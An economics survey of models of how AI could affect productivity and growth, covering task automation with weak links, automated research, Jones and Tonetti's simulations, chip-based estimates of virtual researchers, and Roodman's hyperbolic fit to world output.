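Two 2024 estimates of AI's effect on productivity over a decade differ widely. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of at most 1%, and Aghion and Bunel's a gain of about 7%. Since American TFP growth has averaged 1.2% a year since 1950, Acemoglu's figure would be hard to detect in the data, whereas Aghion and Bunel's would raise growth by more than half. Both forecasts were made early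 in the spread of AI and are of little use for predicting growth in an economy where machines do most tasks.

### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks are complements. Firms automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker.

At the moment of switching, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. TFP growth is therefore

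g_TFP = (g_Z + g_P) + α(g_M − g_P)

Here g_P and g_M are the rates at which people and machines get better at given tasks, g_Z covers all other sources of productivity growth, and α is capital's share of income. The second term is the extra growth from using machines.

The data on output, inputs and income shares come from US government statistics. They cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software) from 1987 to 2017. In private business, labour productivity (B) grew by 2.3% a year, while capital productivity (A) fell by 1.0% a year. In the task model, capital productivity fell despite decades of rapid progress in machinery because the capital stock had to cover more and more tasks.

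To separate g_M from the other terms, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks are, on average, at least as costly in labour as those that people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculation, are often easy for machines, while the reverse is true of walking and handling objects.

They also need to know how many tasks were automated in each decade, but official statistics don't include this. For each sector, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. They call this solution "heroic". By these estimates, the average automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

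With σ = 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year raises labour productivity by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. This accounts for all of the measured 2.3% and leaves at most −0.1% a year for g_Z + g_P, so nearly all TFP growth must have come from better machines. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in private business, and at least 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. The figure for people may seem low because the statistics already remove the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti add that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably invert a matrix little better than a graduate of 1950.

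Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had automated no further tasks. At least 87% of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely productive at a third of all tasks, but their share of income would have fallen almost to zero, so further improvements would hardly have affected output. Freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 28% of TFP growth in agriculture. For the other industries, where the freeze begins only in 1987, the losses range from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles. They take the pace of invention as given, although they acknowledge that inventors would have worked on different things if their machines could not take over new tasks.

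The ChatGPT estimates are the least secure part of the analysis. The share of tasks that counts as automated depends on how finely the list divides the work, and the results have no margins of error yet. If the true automation rate were half as high, g_Z + g_P could be as much as 1.1% a year and the minimum lead of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, so the data would be compatible with a much smaller role for automation. The result is less sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation would still have removed at least 57% of TFP growth.

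### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth with a model in which new ideas improve machines, which leads firms to automate more tasks. The resulting output pays for more research, which produces more ideas. In one simulation, machines improve at the rate seen in private business as a whole, so AI continues past patterns. The other applies the computer industry's much faster rate to the whole economy. For each, they consider three long-run cases: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or people's share shrinks forever without reaching zero. The tasks that people might keep for decades include running a kindergarten class and caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia.

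If past patterns continue, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. The three long-run cases are almost identical for the first 75 years and then diverge. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if some tasks always need people, it falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

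In a simulation where the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, exceeds 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The starting rate is about twice the long-run American average, so the dates are best read as years since the change began. Even with such fast progress, the weak links delay the explosion in income by about 40 years.

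A single number summarises the strength of the feedback in the case where people's share of tasks shrinks without reaching zero:

Φ = (λ/β) · [θ_P + θ_M · α/(1 − α)]

Jones and Tonetti set λ/β, the returns to research effort divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at one third. θ_P and θ_M are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. Capital's share settles at about 36%, so α/(1 − α) is roughly 0.57. With θ_P at 0.5 and θ_M at 4.13, Φ is 0.95 for private business. Using the computer industry's θ_M of 9.96 instead raises Φ to 2.06.

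Growth explodes if Φ is above one and approaches Φn/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below one, where n is the population growth rate. For private business with n at 1%, this limit is 19% a year, though the economy takes centuries to get close to it. Long-run growth would halve if the population grew by 0.5% a year and would be zero if the population were constant. With a slightly higher Φ, growth would explode instead.

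Earlier versions of the work show the same sensitivity. In slides from 9 January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5, which gave a Φ of 1.40 and an eventual explosion even if people always kept a shrinking set of tasks. Freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 134% of later TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen. In a paper released six days later, they described the loss as "essentially all" TFP growth and put income in 2060 at 19% above the steady path. They also warned that the numbers could change once they improved on the ChatGPT estimates. In February, Balsinde (2026) summarized Jones and Tonetti's talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, and reported that full automation would lead to infinite income in about two centuries.

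The 29 March version, the source of the main figures above, lowered σ to 0.3. This removed the explosion from the intermediate case but only reduced the estimated income gain for 2060 from 19% to 13%. The model's forecasts for the next few decades are therefore much less sensitive to σ than its long-run forecasts.

Jones presented newer numbers on 1 May 2026 in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The path that continues past patterns hardly changed, and its income in 2060 is now 15% above that of the steady path. Growth in the fast simulation, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", is now higher, at 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

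### Objections to the speed and the calibration

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). The blogger accepts the model's structure but not its automation rate, arguing that AI systems can now transfer what they learn from one task to another and that this change is too recent to appear in data that end between 2017 and 2023. The post cites measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of task AI can complete is increasing rapidly, and predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030.

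According to the ChatGPT estimates, people did 19% of tasks in 2023. Reducing this to 1% would take about 173 years at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, and 70 years at the computer industry's 4.2%. Reaching 1% by 2030 would require firms to automate about a third of the remaining tasks every year. AI's progress on cognitive work makes automation much faster than the historical rate plausible for that work. The 2030 forecast is much less certain for physical work, because it relies mainly on extending the same trend to robots and on a few demonstrations of dexterity.

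Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck, but this is true only of the tasks people used to do. In the same post, he expects other limits, such as energy, to hold growth back after 2030. The effect of those limits would again depend on how easily other inputs could replace the scarce one.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises the January version for treating AI like any earlier technology. One objection is that ideas in the model improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks, where most of the income is. But companies had the same incentive throughout the period since 1950, so the measured automation rate already includes its effect. The objection holds only if AI makes it easier for companies to act on that incentive.

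Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a kind of labour that investment can multiply. In the equations, these would be a second type of capital. They would speed up growth only if they were better than other machines at the last remaining tasks, so their effect would still depend on how hard those tasks are to automate.

The objection that research parameters may change is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the past rate. Coey suggests that AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β. If β fell from 3 to 2 with everything else unchanged, Φ for private business would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, and growth would eventually explode even without the computer industry's rate of progress. Nobody has yet measured such a change, and Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

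A further objection is that people and machines often do a task together. If better machines also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, assuming that machines simply replace people understates growth. Jones and Tonetti assume, based on judgement, that people become 0.5% more productive each year. If people always keep some tasks, growth eventually falls to that rate. AI tools that doubled the rate would also double long-run growth in that case, but only to 1% a year.

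### Automation that feeds on data

Aghion and colleagues took the pace of automation as given, because they saw too little evidence to say what determines it. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia make that pace depend on data. As data accumulate, machines can do more tasks, which can eventually lead to runaway growth in output even though the tasks are complements.

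A simplified version shows how this could happen. Suppose that each year's output adds an equal amount of data, and that the share of tasks people still do falls in proportion to D^(−m), where D is the stock of data and m measures how useful data are for automation. Labour productivity B then rises in proportion to D^(m/(1 − σ)). As long as capital keeps pace, output does too, so the growth of the data stock follows

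dD/dt ∝ D^(m/(1 − σ))

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is above one. At σ = 0.5, this requires m above 0.5, so each doubling of the data must remove more than 29% of the remaining tasks. At σ = 0.3, it must remove more than 38%. A lower σ, meaning stronger weak links, therefore raises the requirement but does not rule out runaway growth. Below the threshold, output keeps rising but its growth rate falls over time.

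However, capital could not keep up with hyperbolic growth for long. Once K/b fell to L/(1 − b), machines would be the scarce input, and more data would not lead to further automation until people built more machines. Output could then grow only as fast as the capital stock, unless the machines also improved.

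## Growth when machines do the research

Machines may take over research before they take over most production. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 comparison of 11 occupational groups in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. If production always needs workers and machines replace people only in research, better technology makes the economy richer, which pays for more research machines. But each new idea is also harder to find, so growth accelerates only if research effort rises fast enough to make up for that difficulty.

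### The semi-endogenous research equation

Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for this problem in 1995. With A again standing for technology in general, technology grows at the rate

g_A = δ · A^(−β) · L^λ

Here L is the number of researchers, a constant share of the population in this model, and δ is a scaling constant. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the same research team achieves an eighth of its former growth rate once technology has doubled. The exponent λ measures how progress scales with the number of researchers. It is normally below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 41%.

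Growth is steady only if A^(−β) and L^λ offset each other exactly. That requires β times the growth rate of technology to equal λ times the growth rate of the population, n, so

g_A = n · λ/β

Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the technology, while the long-run growth rate still depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third for the American economy as a whole. With 1% population growth, technology and output per person would then both grow by only 0.33% a year. Rich countries have far exceeded this rate because their research workforces grew much faster than their populations, which cannot continue forever.

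Ekerdt and Wu estimate that 1% population growth supports technology growth of about 0.6% a year. They argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research, so a headcount exaggerates how much research effort has grown. Since the same progress came from less effort, the returns to effort must have been higher than a headcount would imply.

### Replacing researchers with capital

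Suppose that machines now do all the research. Capital and labour are still gross complements in production, so output is roughly proportional to AL, and the capital stock grows in step with output. Putting capital in the place of researchers gives

g_A ∝ A^(−β) · K^λ ∝ A^(−β) · (AL)^λ = A^(λ − β) · L^λ

Technology now appears with a positive exponent as well as a negative one, because it enlarges the economy that supplies the research machines. With a constant population, growth sustains itself only if λ/β is at least one. Growth is steady if the ratio equals one, hyperbolic if it is larger, and ever slower if it is smaller.

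*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the same condition for hyperbolic growth in a model without a growing economy. Here A is the efficiency of AI software, and the amount of AI labour is A multiplied by a fixed stock of computing power. A then grows according to dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β), which is hyperbolic when λ exceeds β.

Both estimates for the whole economy are below one. If λ were 1 and β were 3, each doubling of technology would take four times as long as the one before it. Progress would slow even more with human research and a constant population, where each doubling would take eight times as long as the last.

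If the population grows, automated research does settle at a steady rate, which is

g_A = n · λ/(β − λ)

With 1% population growth and λ/β at one third, automation raises technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. At three fifths, it raises growth from 0.6% to 1.5%. The gain increases steeply as the ratio approaches one, and a ratio of 0.9 would give 9% a year. The model's predictions therefore range from a barely noticeable change to explosive growth, depending on λ/β, and the two best-known estimates of that ratio differ by almost a factor of two.

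### Virtual researchers and a temporary burst

Growth could be much faster for a time before it settles at these long-run rates, because research machines can multiply more quickly than people.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. They base this on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 computations a second.

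Newer data give a larger number of virtual researchers. The research group Epoch AI counts chips from the five largest designers and converts them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a world total of more than 15 million. One H100 can perform almost 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so these chips could run about 30 million virtual researchers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Growth of that size would raise the number of virtual researchers to about 77 million.

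All of these figures depend on the comparison with the brain. If a virtual researcher needed 100 times as much computation, the 77 million would shrink to less than a million. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, so their specifications overstate what they can do. Most of them serve customers, but a tenth of the capacity would still run nearly 8 million virtual researchers, enough to almost double the world's research workforce.

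The table shows technology growth if research effort rises tenfold overnight and then resumes its earlier growth of 1% a year. The figures use a λ/β of one third and exclude the further machines that the extra output would pay for.

| Years after the jump | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 0 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.95% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 0.81% |
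| 100 | 0.50% | 0.57% |

In both columns, technology ends up 2.15 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, because a tenfold rise in effort multiplies the level of technology by 10^(λ/β). The speed of the burst depends on λ itself, but Bloom and co-authors could estimate only the ratio λ/β, so their data do not show which column is more accurate.

Research effort could also keep rising. If it grew 2.6-fold every year, technology growth would climb towards 38% a year, but the cost would rise quickly too. Computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At that pace, spending on chips would have to nearly double every year. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information processing equipment at less than 2% of American GDP in 2024. Starting from 2%, chip spending would reach a fifth of GDP in about three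 and a half years. By then, technology growth would have risen from 0.33% to about 7% if λ is 1. After that, research machines could not outgrow the economy for much longer unless the research itself made chips much cheaper.

Even a temporary burst of this kind could have permanent effects. If machines that can do every job in production are possible, faster research would bring them sooner. The acceleration could then lead directly into the capital-driven growth of a fully automated economy, rather than fading as it would if only research were automated.

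### Whether machines would earn better returns

Both estimates of λ/β are based on research done by people, and the ratio could be higher when machines do the research. To make growth self-sustaining, it would have to triple from Bloom and co-authors' figure or rise by two thirds from Ekerdt and Wu's.

One argument for a higher λ is that additional computing power can make a single system larger, whereas additional human researchers always come as separate brains, which can exchange ideas only slowly. Trammell and Korinek liken this to the difference between people scattered on their own farmsteads and people who can gather in laboratories and cities. Anyone who had seen only the farmsteads would underestimate how much a larger population helps research.

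Machine researchers could also lower β, the degree to which ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Ajay Agrawal and co-authors suggest that ideas get harder to find partly because a human mind can consider only small combinations of them. A related argument is that as knowledge accumulates, each scientist can learn a smaller share of it and must specialise more narrowly. An AI system that had absorbed many fields would not face this limit, although harder experiments and exhausted possibilities could still slow it down.

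Ekerdt and Wu found that when a country doubles its research workforce, it has to recruit people who are less suited to the work. Copying also removes this problem, because a company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many copies of its best model. This supports using a ratio of three fifths rather than one third, but not a higher one.

Returns also appear to diminish more slowly in the industries that supply AI. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the ratio at around one, possibly slightly higher, for software and comfortably above one for chip technology. These industries would greatly affect growth if research needed only computation.

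Research may also need information that only ordinary economic activity produces. Making many batteries is part of how a firm learns to make them cheaply, and doctors learn about a drug's rare side effects as patients use it. If such information is a gross complement to research effort, a growing number of virtual researchers would eventually run short of it. Trammell and Korinek think language models may already face a version of this problem. The models improved quickly because developers could draw on the internet, but further progress may require developers to collect what people learn on the job.

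A shortage of this kind would not necessarily stop the feedback. If the supply of useful information grows in proportion to output, it can replace capital in the research equation, and the condition λ ≥ β stays the same. But the research sector could no longer grow faster than the rest of the economy, so the temporary burst would be much smaller.

### Limits on parallel research

The semi-endogenous model explains why growth did not speed up as the number of researchers rose: ideas became harder to find. Endogenous growth models, in which a constant population can sustain a constant growth rate, need another explanation. Some of them assume that research can use only so many people at once. Technology then grows at the rate

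g_A ∝ f(L)

where f rises with the number of researchers but never exceeds a ceiling. A ceiling could exist because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whether ten people or ten million are available to analyse it.

Suppose the growth ceiling is 4% a year and present research effort produces 2%, with f(L) = 4% · L/(L + 1) and L starting at one. A tenfold increase in effort raises growth to 3.6%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 3.96%. The gain is permanent, unlike the burst in the semi-endogenous model, but automation can never raise growth above 4%.

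The historical data cannot easily distinguish the two models. If λ and β are both close to zero, research effort has little effect on growth and ideas barely get harder to find, which is roughly what a ceiling implies. If both are large, adding researchers helps a great deal, but ideas get harder to find much faster. The ratio λ/β could be one third in either case.

Automated research might raise the ceiling as well as approach it. Machines can run some experiments as simulations, and faster chips speed up every computational step. Trammell and Korinek represent this by multiplying f by another function, h(A), which rises with technology. Growth could then accelerate without limit if h rose without limit, but they consider the shape of h speculative for now.

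Ord reaches a stricter conclusion about hyperbolic growth by considering how long each round of the feedback takes. In AI research, a round might consist of designing a new system, training it and using it to help develop its successor. If every round takes at least six months, at most 20 fit into a decade, and AI cannot become infinitely capable in 20 finite steps, however large each step is. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds become so short that infinitely many fit before that date.

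This requirement is not visible in the research equation, which treats feedback as continuous. The equation's form also excludes any growth between exponential and hyperbolic. Ord gives the counterexample dA/dt = A · log(A), which produces double-exponential growth and so stays finite at every date. Growth can therefore be extremely fast even if each round has a minimum length, though it cannot reach a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

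### Creative destruction

Even if faster research is technically possible, firms may not find it worth paying for. In models that follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter, an innovator earns monopoly profits until a rival develops something better. Faster innovation shortens that period and so reduces the reward for innovating.

Suppose a new product earns $1 million a year until a rival displaces it, and investors require a return of 5%. If the chance of displacement is 10% a year, the monopoly is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.10), or $6.7 million. If AI triples the rate of innovation across the industry, the chance rises to 30% and the value falls to $2.9 million. Firms will keep up the faster pace only if AI also reduces the expected cost of a successful innovation by at least 57%. If innovation kept accelerating without limit, the expected life of each monopoly would shrink towards zero.

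Many models of this type treat capital as the only input to research, so in a sense their research is already fully automated. They do not predict explosive growth, because growth stops rising once innovations arrive too quickly to repay their cost. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which partial automation even reduces growth. In that case, innovation takes two stages and AI speeds up one of them. This shortens the monopoly earned by firms that succeed at the other stage, so they invest less.

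*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) applies the same mechanism to firms' choice of research. Firms in the model innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields succeeds less often, but it brings larger advances and opens up more possibilities for later researchers, including the rivals who will displace the innovator. AI makes distant combinations easier and also speeds up everyone's research.

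In simulations of one model, firms attempt more radical work as AI takes over the first research tasks. Past some share of automated tasks, the threat from rivals can outweigh the technical advantage, and firms turn to incremental work. Total growth may continue to rise because innovations arrive more often, or it may rise and then fall. More automation makes research less ambitious only if the model assumes that radical innovations create more openings for competitors.

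Evidence on the direction of research is mixed so far. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. But AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, led to more basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown. Neither finding measures the effect of competition between firms.

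Creative destruction limits only the research that monopoly profits pay for. Governments and universities fund research for other reasons, and a single company that dominated an industry would have less fear of being displaced. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to think private firms might hold back on research than to rule out explosive growth.

### Bottlenecks within research

In the models discussed so far, machines either do all the research or easily replace the people who do it. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers machines that can do only some of it. In his model, research consists of complementary tasks, such as forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and analysing the results. The pace of research depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall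 progress.

When a machine makes one task cheaper, a laboratory with a fixed budget can spend the savings on other tasks. The table shows how much faster research proceeds than if people did every task, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. The columns show how many times more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person.

| Share of research tasks machines can do | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
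|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 28 | 84 | 100 |
| 99% | 84 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 | Unlimited |

As in the economy as a whole, infinitely good machines that do only half of the tasks can at most quadruple the pace of research. A small improvement in the machines raises the pace by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. When machines account for 20% of spending, making them 10% better speeds up research by about 2%.

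That share tends to fall as machines improve, because the laboratory needs to spend less on the tasks they do well. In the table's first row, it falls from 50% when machines and people are equally cost-effective to 9% when machines are 100 times better. Making machines more intelligent at the same tasks therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, while automating another task becomes more valuable.

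The size of the effect should vary widely between fields. Software research is done largely on computers, but developing a cancer drug also involves tests on cells, animals and patients. The earlier condition, λ ≥ β, applies to a field only once machines can do practically all of its tasks. Until then, the supply of human researchers limits progress.

### Better AI without cheaper computation

AI research is the field that machines could automate most completely, and the opposite bottleneck can appear there. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of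 computing power, and doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

Gains in efficiency alone are limited by the weak links described in the previous section. Gains in capability alone cannot sustain the pace of progress, because they spread the same computing power over more tasks without adding labour. Suppose a laboratory's computers can supply as much work as its human staff. If AI could suddenly do every research task, total research effort would be at most twice what the staff could achieve alone. Later gains in capability could not raise it, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

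A lasting acceleration therefore requires two inequalities to hold at once:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/[(1 − σ)β] > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. η is the percentage increase in efficiency when AI technology advances by 1%, and μ is the corresponding percentage decrease in the share of tasks that only people can do. The left-hand sides are the returns to research in efficiency and in capability. The human share has to shrink fast enough, but full automation is not necessary.

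Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, barely above the threshold. This is the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92 in logarithmic terms) divided by that of research staff at leading AI laboratories (0.86). The efficiency data come mainly from the fall in the computation that openly available models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and slightly under half of the growth comes from better software rather than more computing power. Given how long the tasks in METR's collection take people, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

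Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. The ranges reflect disagreement between published estimates rather than known odds, so the 49% is not a forecast. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, and this result depends less on the exact threshold than the 49% does.

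Faster growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete would hardly change the conclusion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to a lasting acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

The capability estimate assumes that AI research consists of tasks whose lengths are distributed like those in METR's collection of software and research problems with measured completion times. Work such as choosing a research direction may not fit that pattern. The model also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out what they need for training new systems and testing ideas. If computing power for experiments were scarcer, even rapid gains in efficiency might not be enough. The assumption of a fixed stock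 of chips has the opposite effect. It is reasonable over a few months, but over several years a laboratory could make up for slow efficiency growth by buying more chips.

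## Feedback between research, chips and production

Better technology raises output, people invest part of that output in capital, and some of that capital does research, which improves technology further. On most current estimates, ideas get harder to find too quickly for automated research alone to sustain accelerating growth with a constant population. When machines also take over much of production, this feedback can become strong enough to sustain it.

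### A condition for the combined loop

Trammell and Korinek describe the loop with two equations for an economy with a constant population:

Y ∝ AK^α and g_A ∝ A^(−β) · K^ξ

Here A stands for technology in general, α is capital's exponent in production and ξ is its exponent in research. A 1% rise in capital therefore raises output by α per cent and speeds up technological progress by ξ per cent. If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ, the returns to research effort.

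If people invest a steady share of output, the capital stock eventually grows in proportion to output. The first equation then becomes K ∝ AK^α, which gives

K ∝ A^(1/(1 − α))

A 1% improvement in technology thus raises capital and output by more than 1%, because the extra output pays for capital that produces still more output. The total is 1.5% if α is one third and 3% if α is two thirds. Putting this result into the research equation gives

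g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1 − α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is positive, which requires

ξ/(1 − α) > β

If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential. If the left side is smaller, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls towards zero.

Suppose that β is 3, in line with Bloom and co-authors' estimate for the American economy, and that machines do all the research with ξ = 1. The condition becomes 1/(1 − α) > 3, which requires α to exceed two thirds. If α is one third, about its present value, the left side is 1.5 and each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to 35% of its previous level. If α is 0.8, the left side is 5 and each doubling quadruples the growth rate.

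The condition can also be written as α + ξ/β > 1, which makes estimates easier to compare. With Bloom and co-authors' estimate of one third for ξ/β, capital's exponent in production, α, would have to double. With Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of three fifths, it would only have to rise above 0.4. Moderate automation of production could therefore be enough, but only if research is fully automated and the more optimistic estimate is right.

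If machines can do all the work in production, α equals one and output is proportional to AK. As under perfect substitution, capital can grow exponentially even if technology stands still, so research effort keeps rising no matter how hard ideas become to find. With β = 3 and ξ = 1, the economy approaches a path on which capital grows 16-fold each time technology doubles. An eightfold increase in capital offsets the greater difficulty of finding ideas, and the remaining factor of two doubles the rate of technological progress. With a higher β, each doubling of technology needs more capital, but progress still accelerates. Full automation of production therefore meets the condition for any β, as long as machines do some of the research.

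Production need not be completely automated either. At α = 0.95 and β = 3, ξ only has to exceed 0.15.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a numerical example in which every input can grow. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 units to 6. Output then rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

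### People in place of machines

The same equations describe the distant past if people take the place of capital. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so higher output mainly increased the population rather than living standards. Larger populations had more ideas, which raised output again. Trammell and Korinek point out that Michael Kremer used such a model in 1993 to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years.

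In Kremer's simplest case, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic. A population that grows by 0.1% a year would grow by 1% a year once it was ten times as large.

Ideas may have been just as hard to find in farming economies as they are now. Suppose land earned a quarter of income and everything else, including the number of workers, could grow with output. The exponent α on these growing inputs would be 0.75. Adding one third for research gives 1.08, just enough for growth to accelerate.

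The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published Davidson's 2021 report, dates this change to about 1880 in its summary and notes that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Higher output no longer increased labour, so capital was the only input left in the condition. Its exponent is about one third, and the sum fell well below one.

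In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, argues that AI could restore the loop because people can use output to buy more digital workers. His condition is that the contributions from inputs and ideas add up to more than one. Doubling all the capital and labour in an economy roughly doubles output, which contributes about one, and better ideas add about 0.3, so the total is above one even though ideas are getting harder to find. This is the case of α = 1 again, so the argument depends on machines that can replace people almost everywhere.

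### Roodman's fit to world output

Roodman tested how well a model of accelerating growth fits estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. Without its random shocks, his model is approximately

g_Y = s · Y^B

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

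The random shocks represent events such as the Black Death, and their effects carry forward into later growth. When Roodman simulated 20 alternative histories from 10,000 BCE, growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one but had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. The median explosion date in simulations from that starting point was 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

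The range reflects random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Roodman found signs that it is when he fitted the model only to the data up to each date and compared its prediction with the next actual value. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions.

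A curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. A curve with the same B that starts from 3.7% growth in 2019 would reach infinity around 2070.

### How much the historical evidence supports

Many of the ancient population figures are guesses. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones that supplies much of the data for long-run studies. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates repeat the atlas for many places before 1500. The atlas gives 35% of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones also defended their world total for the year 1 by noting that it fitted "the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. A growth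 curve fitted to these numbers therefore partly reflects the assumptions behind them.

Correcting such errors would probably not remove the acceleration. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), which also relies partly on the atlas, gives a population of 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE and about 580 million around 1693, an average growth rate of 0.04% a year. If the first figure were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the average would still be between 0.02% and 0.06%, far below the 2.1% growth in world population in 1968. It is much harder to tell from the data whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

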